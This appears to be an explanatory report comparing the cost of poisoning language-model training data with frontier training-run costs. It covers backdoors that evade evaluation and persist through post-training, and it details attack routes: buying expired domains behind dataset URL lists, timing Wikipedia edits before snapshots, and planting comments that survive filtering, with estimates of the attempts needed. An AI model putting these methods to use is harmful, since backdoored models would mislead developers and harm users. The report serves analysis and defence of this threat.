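# The cost of poisoning training data compared with the cost of training a frontier AI model

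## Data poisoning and the three cost comparisons

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that an AI model trained on it behaves in a way its developer did not intend. The concern is greatest for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because developers train them mostly on text from the public web. Almost anyone can add to that text, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out.

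Published figures suggest that poisoning training data costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for $60. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, changed the behaviour of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) by adding 250 documents to its training text. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on final training runs, the runs that produce released models.

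Dividing $500 million by $60 gives a ratio of about eight million to one, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The $60 would have paid for images, while the 250 documents went into a text model that is small by current standards. The $500 million covered several models, according to Epoch AI, the research organisation that made the estimate. Even a ratio of matching figures would be directly relevant to only one of three questions that people tend to confuse: how much an attack puts at stake, whether anyone has a reason to attack, and whether attackers or defenders would win a spending contest.

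### How developers make a language model, and where outside text enters

Developers start work on a model by collecting text. They disclose little about their sources, but the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) set a common minimum for disclosure, and the summaries that companies now publish show the main sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages that the company's own crawler fetched between about 2018 and December 2025. It also lists non-public data from partners and other third parties, user conversations from products such as ChatGPT (subject to opt-outs), material that vendors and hired professionals wrote for training, and synthetic text from other models. The text totals more than 10 trillion tokens, the units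 of text a model reads, which average about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources, also totaling more than 10 trillion tokens, and adds physical texts that the company acquired.

Outsiders wrote most of this material, but some channels are easier for a stranger to use than others. A stranger can publish a web page in minutes but would have to be hired before writing training examples for a vendor. Synthetic text has no outside author, though the models that generate it were trained on web text.

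Even if an attacker publishes a page, a developer may not train on it. The chance that a text placed on the web ends up in the final training corpus is its inclusion probability, and the public summaries are too general for an outsider to work it out. AIAL (2026), an accountability research group in Dublin, scored Anthropic's section on public datasets at about 18 out of 100 for completeness. The image datasets behind the $60 figure are unusual because their maintainers publish the list of web addresses, so an attacker can know in advance which addresses are included.

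Next the developer filters the collected data. OpenAI describes filtering for quality and safety, and removing repeated text (deduplication). Automated tools do nearly all of this work because nobody can read trillions of tokens. Carlini and colleagues describe manual curation as infeasible even for datasets of billions of items. Filtering lowers a poisoned page's inclusion probability, but developers tune most filters to catch poor or unlawful text, and a poisoned page may be well written and lawful.

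The next stage, pretraining, is the largest. A program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token, and adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Over trillions of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts, and any other patterns in the text, including any that someone planted. Some developers add an intermediate stage on selected material. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a model whose developers released the data for every stage, describes a "midtraining" mix meant to prepare the model for reasoning tasks. It also describes a large collection of scientific PDFs used to train the model to handle long documents.

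A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reproduces the pipeline of an early OpenAI assistant as an example. In that pipeline, the developer first fine-tunes the model on ideal answers. People then compare alternative answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their preferences. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the assistant generates answers and the training program reinforces those that the reward model scores highly. These steps use much less data than pretraining, and the data is of higher quality than pretraining's raw web text.

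Outside text also enters during post-training, though through more limited routes. NIST notes that developers may collect instruction data and human feedback from large numbers of people, and Souly and colleagues raise the possibility that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who supply this data. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route much less than that of poisoning through the web. After post-training, the developer tests the model's abilities and safety, then releases it.

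Two other kinds of attack lie outside this pipeline or act on a different part of it. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters, for instance by offering a tampered model for others to download. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that a finished model reads. Neither requires the attacker to get anything into a training corpus, so their costs depend on different factors.

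### Poison count and poisoning rate

There are two ways to measure how much poison a model receives. The poison count is the number of poisoned documents the model sees in training. The poisoning rate is poisoned data as a share of all training data. The choice of measure changes the estimated cost of an attack by orders of magnitude.

The poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for their 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for their 13-billion-parameter model, a rate about twenty times lower. Earlier studies had generally assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that share is 10 billion tokens, or about six million documents of the same average length. Growth in training data protects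 large models if an attacker needs a fixed share, but not if a fixed number of documents is enough. In the latter case, growth may even help the attacker by offering more places to put the same few documents. Nobody has published a controlled test at 10 trillion tokens of whether the share or the number matters.

### Three aims

Attackers can want quite different things from poisoned data, and both the price and the chance of discovery vary with the aim.

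One aim of poisoning is to make the model's output worse or useless. Ordinary bad data is unlikely to make a large model worse overall because, as Carlini and colleagues observe, large models tolerate a lot of random noise. A general decline is also the easiest change to notice, because a developer who measures performance before release will see it.

Another aim is to shift what the model says on a particular topic, such as a company, a medicine or a historical event, without changing the rest. This is close to what NIST calls targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output on a small number of chosen inputs. A broad test of ability may not include a question on the topic, and a slanted answer can look like an ordinary mistake or a view common on the web. However, the planted text has to compete with any honest text on the same subject.

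The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a rare string of characters or an ordinary phrase, and the behaviour can range from producing nonsense to ignoring a safety rule. Researchers have concentrated on backdoors partly because they are hard to detect. Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can miss them, since an evaluator who does not know the trigger has little reason to type it.

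A backdoor planted in pretraining also has to last through post-training, a property called persistence. The newest evidence suggests that it can. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that survived clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and tests of general ability did not reveal it.

These aims can overlap. The 250-document experiment used a backdoor to degrade the model's output, which was gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, chose gibberish because researchers can measure it directly on a pretrained model. The company calls the behaviour low-stakes and notes that earlier work found more harmful behaviours harder to plant. The cost of making a model produce gibberish is therefore a poor guide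 to the cost of making it write insecure code or favour a political party.

### Three comparisons of cost

Suppose a jeweller and a dentist occupy separate buildings that cost $5 million each. A $1 brick will break the front window of either, so the ratio of building cost to attack cost is five million to one for both. A burglar has much more reason to break the jeweller's window, but the ratio doesn't reflect that.

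You also can't tell from the ratio who would win if the attacks continued. If each brick costs the vandal $1 and each new pane costs the owner $600, a determined vandal can outlast the owner. But if the owner fits a $3,000 shutter that stops bricks altogether, the vandal has to buy cutting equipment and spend a noisy fifteen minutes using it, perhaps at every visit, even though the building still costs $5 million.

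Comparing the cost of a poisoning attack with the cost of training the model is like comparing the price of a brick with the price of a building. It gives a sense of the stakes, since a small outlay may damage a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. But training cost is only a rough measure of the loss. A poisoned model can keep most of its value if the planted behaviour is narrow and the developer can remove it. The loss can also exceed the training cost if the model does harm when people use it. The ratio of training cost to attack cost also depends on which spending is counted. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its research and development computing in 2024, so counting that whole budget would make the ratio about ten times larger even though the attack is the same.

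Whether anyone attacks depends on the attacker's cost against the attacker's expected gain. For someone who cares only about money, poisoning is worthwhile when

p × V > C

where C is the full cost of the attempt, including the risk of punishment, V is what success would be worth, and p is the chance of success. The developer's training bill does not appear. It can matter indirectly, because expensive models tend to have many users and that may raise V, but an attacker gains nothing merely from the fact that a model was expensive.

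The chance of success is the product of four chances: that the text gets into the corpus, that the model learns the behaviour from it, that the behaviour persists through post-training, and that someone later supplies the trigger or asks about the topic. In a hypothetical case where each is one half, the chance of success is 1 in 16, and an attempt that costs $1,000 pays off on average only if success is worth more than $16,000. If the chance of getting into the corpus falls to 1 in 100 and the others stay at one half, success must be worth more than $800,000, although the poison costs the same.

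Anthropic similarly argues, without the arithmetic, that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the training data rather than by the number of documents they could insert, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The record up to 2023 fits this view. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, despite the low prices they had found, and suggested that earlier research had neglected how an attacker would get the data in. The lack of known attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful backdoor may go unnoticed, but it does suggest that low prices alone had not produced a visible wave of attacks.

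The outcome of a spending contest between an attacker and a defender depends on marginal costs, meaning what the attacker must pay for a little more success and what the defender must pay to cancel it. To counter the $60 attack, Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes, so that anyone downloading the data can detect a substitution. They describe the defence as low in overhead, and six of the ten datasets they examined adopted their integrity checks, although the checks also reject harmless changes, such as a resized image. This form of attack is therefore cheap to counter as well as to carry out, and the eight-million-to-one ratio has no bearing on the outcome.

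Web text is harder to protect because a hash only shows whether a page has changed since the maintainer first recorded it, which doesn't help if the page was malicious from the start. To catch such pages, a developer has to screen the whole corpus for perhaps a few hundred documents. The defender's spending therefore depends on the number of documents examined rather than the number the attacker pays to plant, though one round of screening may guard against many attackers.

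Anthropic nonetheless calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers must commit to their documents before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. The argument is sound on timing, but it comes from a developer explaining why publishing the research was safe, and it includes no figures for what either side would spend.

Training cost matters in one case, when a developer finds the poison after pretraining. Before pretraining, the developer could have just deleted the documents, but now their influence has to be removed from the model. The exact methods NIST describes for this involve retraining, either from scratch or from a saved earlier stage.

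## What a frontier training run costs: company accounts and cost models

Frontier developers rarely publish the cost of a single training run. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic filed a prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US securities regulator on October 26. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, the filing gave the clearest view yet of what such companies spend. But the prospectus is vague about individual runs. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which paraphrases the revised version, a run may last weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, with "no guarantee" that it will succeed.

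"Many millions" could mean $20 million or $900 million, so outsiders have to estimate the cost themselves. They start from either the amount of computation in the run or the hardware used.

### From arithmetic to dollars

Training a model comes down to an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Researchers count these as floating-point operations, or FLOP, and Epoch AI keeps a database of how many went into each notable model. Denain and Wu convert that count into money with one equation:

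cost in dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A GPU is the type of chip most developers train on, and its peak is the fastest rate at which it can calculate. Chips never sustain that rate in training because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. Multiplying the achieved speed by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives the work one chip does per hour. Dividing the run's total FLOP by that figure gives the number of GPU-hours, which the developer pays for at the rental price.

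Denain and Wu assume a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the rating of Nvidia's H800 chip at 16-bit precision. They also assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

A hypothetical training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP (a round number, not a company's disclosure) would take about 140 million GPU-hours on H800s running at their peak of about 3.56 × 10^18 operations per hour. At 23% utilisation, the geometric middle of the range, it would take about 613 million GPU-hours, or more than eight months on a cluster of 100,000 chips. At $2.12 per GPU-hour, the middle of the price range, the run would cost about $1.3 billion.

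The result is sensitive to both assumptions. With 35% utilisation and a price of $1.50, the same run costs $600 million; with 15% and $3.00, it costs $2.8 billion. Both inputs are unlikely to fall at the low-cost or high-cost end together, so Denain and Wu use a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws utilisation and price at random 50,000 times and records the spread of the resulting costs. They treat the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles. If the two inputs also vary independently, the hypothetical run has an 80% chance of costing between about $750 million and $2.2 billion.

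That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, including differences in hardware. The H800 has slower memory and slower links between chips than Nvidia's H100. Because they were studying Chinese companies, Denain and Wu lowered their utilisation range to allow for this. A developer with better chips would probably pay less for the same run. Training at lower numerical precision also saves money. For 8-bit training, Denain and Wu raise the peak to 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP per second, which would cut the cost in the example from $1.3 billion to about $850 million at the same utilisation.

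Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raises the cost, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently than learning from text does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text, but 1% to 10% in their appendix. This discrepancy matters a great deal if the stage is large. If a fifth of the run's FLOP went to reinforcement learning, that fifth alone would cost about $300 million at 20% utilisation and about $6 billion at 1%, using the middle price. The estimate of $1.3 billion is therefore reasonable to within a factor of two for a run that is mostly pretraining, but much less reliable for one that is not.

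### The 2024 cost model and later evidence

An older approach starts with the hardware. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated what developers had paid for chips, servers and networking, then counted only the value the equipment lost during each run. They assumed that hardware keeps about 72% of its value after a year, since newer chips soon offer more performance for the same money. On this basis, the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million, including electricity, while the hardware had cost about $800 million to buy.

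The twentyfold gap between those two figures often causes confusion. The $40 million figure is the right comparison for the cost of poisoning, because a poisoned run wastes some of the chips' working life but the developer keeps the chips.

As a check, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of each run as if the developer had rented everything from a cloud provider. These estimates were about twice as high on average, partly because cloud prices overstate the costs of companies that own their hardware or have private deals. Denain and Wu's equation is also a rental method, so it should give higher estimates than the 2024 model for the same run.

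The two methods in the 2024 study gave similar growth rates. Across 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out, the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues extended that trend from GPT-4 and projected that a run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. That projection is imprecise, because over nearly four years the low end of the interval leads to about $560 million and the high end to $2.3 billion.

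Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost, including experiments and salaries, for four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B). Hardware accounted for 47% to 64% of the total, research staff for 29% to 49%, and energy for 2% to 6%. The staff share is the least certain of these figures because it relies on the list of contributors to each model's paper and on guesses about how much of their time they spent on the model. It falls to between 19% and 33% if pay excludes company stock. Cottier and colleagues caution against applying the staff share to later models.

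The trend in the 2024 cost model implies that a run at the end of 2024 cost about $190 million, or somewhat under $400 million at rental prices. That fits Denain and Wu's figure of about $500 million for all of OpenAI's final runs that year. It fits less well with a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Cottier and colleagues cite him as saying in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run within the year. If Denain and Wu are right, OpenAI spent only half that on the final runs for all its released models together. Amodei may have been thinking of another developer or counting experiments as well.

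More recent figures show faster growth, but they measure total compute spending rather than the cost of a single run. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts that growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If the cost of the largest run had grown threefold a year since GPT-4, it would reach about $2.6 billion at the start of 2027 instead of $1 billion. But total compute spending includes the chips that serve customers, and a company can triple it by serving more people or running more experiments without tripling the size of any one run. The totals are therefore consistent with a run of around $1 billion but don't confirm one.

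### Final runs are a minority of research spending

Before the final training run, a developer runs experiments at smaller scales, generates synthetic data, and trains models that it never releases. R&D compute means all the computing used to build models, including final runs.

Denain and Wu calculated the share of R&D compute spending that went to final training runs at three companies. For OpenAI in 2024, they put the share at 9.6%, about $500 million out of $5 billion, based on an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The other two companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu took the spending from the listing documents and used the equation above to estimate the cost of each released model. They allowed a lag of one quarter because developers pay for computing some months before they release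 a model.

Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both far smaller companies than OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year that Denain and Wu examined, and Z.ai spent $216 million, so their final runs cost roughly $32 million and $27 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose cost is hard to estimate. Without them, the share drops to about 12%, but this understates the true share because total spending still includes the research behind Hailuo.

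Denain and Wu expected that companies behind the frontier might spend proportionally less on experiments, since they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Because the data cover three companies and the error bars are wide, the safest reading is that final runs use a minority of R&D compute, probably between a tenth and a quarter.

The 2024 cost model assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run, but the newer shares imply multiples of about 4 at MiniMax, 8 at Z.ai and 10 at OpenAI. Some of the difference comes from definitions, because a company's annual research budget also pays for work on future models.

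### What Anthropic's accounts add

Anthropic's prospectus is the best evidence on frontier AI spending in 2026. The figures for OpenAI are two years old, and it has not yet had to publish a prospectus because it postponed its stock market listing until next year.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same period a year earlier, Hindustan Times reports. These costs include cloud provider fees, data centre space, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Of the total, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracts that amount and up to $640 million for free access to Claude, and concludes that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's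 own use of its models.

That last figure is the outlet's estimate, and it differs slightly from R&D compute because it includes uses such as an Anthropic employee drafting an email with Claude. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

The $5.93 billion can still give a rough idea of what Anthropic spends on final runs. If the share Anthropic spent on them was in the same range as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, it would have spent between $570 million and $1.3 billion on final runs in those six months, or $1.1 billion to $2.7 billion over a year at the same pace. That would pay for one or two runs of the size in the example above. The shares come from other companies and mostly from earlier years, so this is only a plausibility check.

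Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing attributes the quarter's operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. The same training run would therefore cost Anthropic less on capacity it booked years ahead than on chips it rented short-term.

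The evidence for 2025 is patchier. A breakdown by Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses that year at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for R&D compute. Both figures come from press reports that predate the prospectus. The prospectus shows revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, so operating costs were about $12.7 billion, or $3 billion more than the press figure. R&D compute may also have cost more than reported.

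Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion by November 10, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). This is the largest number in the filing and the one least related to training. The money buys capacity for every purpose, in many cases through 2045, and the company can use that capacity to train another model if one turns out to be poisoned. Comparing the total with the price of a poisoned web page would therefore greatly overstate how much more training costs than poisoning.

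### Curation and evaluation

The budgets for data curation and evaluation are smaller but more relevant to poisoning, because those are the stages when a developer can catch it. Curation covers collecting and filtering text, licensing data, and paying people to write or rate examples. Evaluation covers testing a model before release.

None of the accounts and models above lists data acquisition or curation separately. Cottier and colleagues leave the cost of acquiring data out of their model, though they call it potentially significant. Epoch AI's company breakdown has categories for R&D compute, compute for serving users, staff and everything else. Curation would be spread across several of these, with filtering under compute, engineers under staff and licence fees under everything else. Tom's Hardware's breakdown of the Anthropic prospectus does not list curation separately either.

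What remains after computing and staff costs sets a loose upper limit on what companies pay outsiders for data. In Epoch AI's breakdown, this remainder was $86 million at MiniMax for the first nine months of 2025 and $48 million at Z.ai for the first six. Licence fees and payments to annotation firms would have to fit within those sums, along with marketing, rent and other overheads. The equivalent figure for Anthropic is $2.9 billion for 2025, but it also includes all salaries and is based on the press reports that turned out too low. It is too large to be a useful limit on what the company pays for data.

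The 2024 cost model gives a slightly better upper bound on the cost of evaluation. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4's entire development cost $90 million, including experiments, failed attempts, fine-tuning and tests. The final training run accounts for $40 million of that, so the hardware cost of evaluation was only part of the remaining $50 million or so. The estimate is for a 2023 model and excludes the pay of the people who design and run the tests.

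These gaps limit how well anyone can compare the costs of attack and defence. The cost of defence depends on curation and evaluation, the two budgets outsiders know least about. The well-documented costs are for computing, most of which does not protect the model.

### Which spending a poisoned model puts at risk

A developer whose model is poisoned can lose the cost of one final training run, but it loses the full amount only if it has to retrain from scratch. The loss is smaller if the poison entered during post-training or if the developer saved a clean version partway through. If nobody finds the backdoor, the developer loses none of its training spending, and any harm falls on users and on the company's reputation.

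A developer that had to retrain a poisoned model from scratch would still keep most of the value of its R&D spending, because its researchers would know from their experiments which methods work. Synthetic text may be an exception, because the developer might not trust text that the poisoned model had written to train later models. Poisoning would put all of a year's final training runs at risk only if the same poisoned documents had gone into every model and each model had learned the behaviour. The first condition is plausible, since a developer can reuse web text it collected years earlier.

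Most of the spending on curation also remains useful, because the developer can reuse the corpus minus the documents it deletes, though it may have to screen the rest again. But the developer has to repeat its evaluations, because tests of the old model reveal little about its replacement.

Repeating a training run can cost a company more than the bill for the run. Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing, so it can't use the chips that repeat a run for customers or for research. Tom's Hardware reports that each dollar of compute brought in $2.08 of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. That is an average across all uses, but it suggests that a $1.3 billion repeat could displace considerably more than $1.3 billion of business. Delay is also costly. Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter is about $184 million a day,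 so a week's sales roughly equal the cost of the run in the example. Withdrawing one model would not stop all sales, but a long withdrawal of a company's main product could easily cost more than training it did.

The table lists possible denominators for the ratio of poisoning cost to training cost, with the exposure of each. The figures come from different years and companies, so they can't be added together into a single budget.

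| Denominator | Estimate | What a poisoned model puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| One final training run | About $1.3 billion for a hypothetical run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, with an 80% interval of $750 million to $2.2 billion, using the equation and ranges of Denain and Wu | All of it if the developer must retrain from scratch, less if a clean saved version exists |
| A year's final runs | About $500 million at OpenAI in 2024; perhaps $1.1 billion to $2.7 billion at Anthropic at its pace in early 2026 | All of it only if the same poison affected every model |
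| A year's R&D compute | About $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024; about $12 billion at Anthropic at its pace in early 2026, including internal use, from the estimate by Tom's Hardware | Little beyond the final run, since the research findings survive |
| Curation | No separate figure in the breakdowns by Epoch AI or Tom's Hardware | Little, apart from the cost of screening the corpus again |
| Evaluation | No separate figure; less than about $50 million of computing for GPT-4, from the model by Cottier and colleagues | The tests of the affected model, which the developer must repeat on its replacement |

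## What it costs to place text in training data: measurements of the web

The cost of getting text into a developer's corpus depends on how much the attacker knows about the developer's sources. If the developer downloads from a published list of web addresses, the attacker only has to gain control of some of them. If the sources are secret, the attacker has to leave text in many places and expect most of it to go unused. Carlini and colleagues measured what addresses on published lists cost in 2022. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely text left in comment sections across the web is to end up in training data.

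### Datasets published as lists of addresses

Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and republishing the images would be expensive and could raise copyright or privacy problems. Researchers download the images from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who registers an expired name can choose what appears at its addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later downloader see different content at the same address.

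To find out how much of the content in web datasets was for sale, researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. The share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in LAION-2B-en, which lists 2.3 billion images, to 6.48% in PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs from 2010. Older datasets were easier to poison, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought the domains behind 0.15% of its images for less than $10,000.

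Carlini and colleagues then priced the expired domains, starting with those that hosted the most images per dollar. One year's control of domains hosting 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost $60. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. A budget of $10,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset.

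The cost per image rises quickly as the share grows. In LAION-400M, $10,000 would have bought an estimated 0.06% of the images, which is only six times as many as $60 would have bought, for about 167 times the money. No budget would have bought 1% of the dataset this way, because only 0.71% of its images were on expired domains. Scaling up the $60 figure to estimate the cost of a larger share therefore gives an answer that is far too low.

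Altering a small part of the training data can be enough to mislead an image model. In a test on their own computers, Carlini and colleagues chose ten pictures and replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images for each one. The replaced images all came from domains that together cost less than $1,000. The model trained on the altered data gave six of the ten pictures the wrong label the researchers had chosen. In a similar test, a safety filter built on the model mistook nine out of ten harmless pictures for unsafe ones.

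The inclusion probability would have been close to one for anyone who downloaded the list after the attacker had bought the domains and didn't check the content, and zero for anyone who already had a copy. To see how many people were exposed, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests for six months. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

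Language models get most of their text from sources such as Common Crawl, which stores the pages themselves, so later changes to a page do not affect the stored copy. However, someone who registers an expired domain may get new text into the next crawl, and no moderator reviews it. Carlini and colleagues spent $0.84 searching ten years of Common Crawl's records for domains, but they did not carry out this attack, so they did not measure how likely the text is to be included.

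Filtering removes most web text, so any planted text that gets through makes up a larger share of what is left. A megabyte of planted text would be 2.5 billionths of Common Crawl. If it survived the filtering that produced CC-100, a smaller multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, it would be 12 millionths of the English portion and 9.1% of the portion for one language with little text online.

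### Wikipedia snapshots

Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes a complete snapshot twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in it permanently. The snapshots follow a predictable schedule, so an attacker could make an edit shortly before one and hope that nobody undoes it in time.

Carlini and colleagues studied 18 months of edit history without making any edits themselves. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour, and an attacker could time an edit to within roughly an hour. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the documents in English Wikipedia. This is well below 32% because they counted an edit as a failure whenever it might have come too late. For the other language editions they examined, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

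These figures use cautious estimates of timing, but they also rest on the assumption that Wikipedia neither limits how fast an attacker can edit nor bans the accounts involved. Carlini and colleagues think such high rates are unlikely in practice.

*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) treated the earlier estimate as 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens and multiplied it by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of an open pretraining corpus. It concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the corpus through Wikipedia alone. But the original estimate counts documents. An attacker who adds a paragraph to an article poisons one document but only a fraction of its tokens, so reaching 0.27% would require replacing the full text of one Wikipedia article in fifteen, which moderators would very likely notice.

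Wikipedia's share also varies between corpora. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the Olmo 3 models. In that corpus, 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of all documents. Developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, as Zhang and colleagues note, so its influence may exceed its share.

The 6.5% figure is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get 250 into the snapshot, and the developer's filters might then remove some. Editing Wikipedia is free, but the attacker would have to cover labour and replace banned accounts. Nobody has measured those costs, so there is no dollar figure for Wikipedia to compare with the $60.

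### What the maintainers changed

LAION-400M is one of the six datasets whose maintainers now publish a hash of each image. COYO-700M, the other dataset behind the $60 figure, instead comes with a looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes to an image, and an attacker can design a picture to match such a fingerprint. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged, but users have to turn it on.

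Checking images against their original hashes takes little computing but discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions 3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had changed harmlessly, but a strict check would discard them all, so a researcher who wants a large dataset has a reason to skip the check.

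Carlini and colleagues suggested two changes to Wikipedia's snapshots. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from an edit made at an arbitrary time. Holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before release would raise the share of malicious edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that the foundation adopted either change.

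### The odds for a public comment

Most of the web has neither a published list nor a public snapshot schedule. An attacker who doesn't know which pages a developer will use can still post text on other people's sites, for instance in the comments under a blog post. Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability of such a comment as a product of three chances:

inclusion probability = chance that the page takes comments × chance that the comment survives text extraction × chance that the page survives filtering

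For the first chance, they scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025 and detected comments on 3.4% of them.

For the second, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages with planted ones, each a short question with its answer. They then ran the program that Dolma 3's developers used to turn web pages into plain text. Such programs discard menus, boilerplate and other material outside the main content, and some discard comments too. In this test, 71.9% of the planted comments remained in the extracted text.

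For the third, they applied Dolma 3's filters in order. Of the pages, 28.8% passed the rules about length, repetition and symbols. Of those, 40.4% passed a test for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a program that scores quality, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three. Removing duplicate pages made no difference.

The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Out of 100,000 pages, about 3,400 would take comments, the planted text would survive extraction on about 2,440 of those, and about 134 would pass the filters. Graf and colleagues give a probability of 0.15% in their introduction. They don't explain the difference, but it is small compared with the other uncertainties.

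The filters seem to respond mainly to the page rather than the comment. Pages with their natural comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, which Graf and colleagues don't consider significantly different from 5.5%. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not rise significantly. The filters score each document as a whole, so a few dozen words in a long page have little effect on the score. This makes a planted comment hard to catch, but it also gives the attacker little control over whether the comment gets through.

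### From a probability to a number of attempts

If every attempt has the same chance p of reaching the corpus, an attacker must make n/p attempts to expect n successes. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. If p is 0.0013, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to expect to place that many.

This is an average, so an attacker who stopped there would fall short of 250 about half the time. About 213,000 attempts would give a 95% chance of reaching 250 if the attempts were independent, but pages on the same website tend to pass or fail together.

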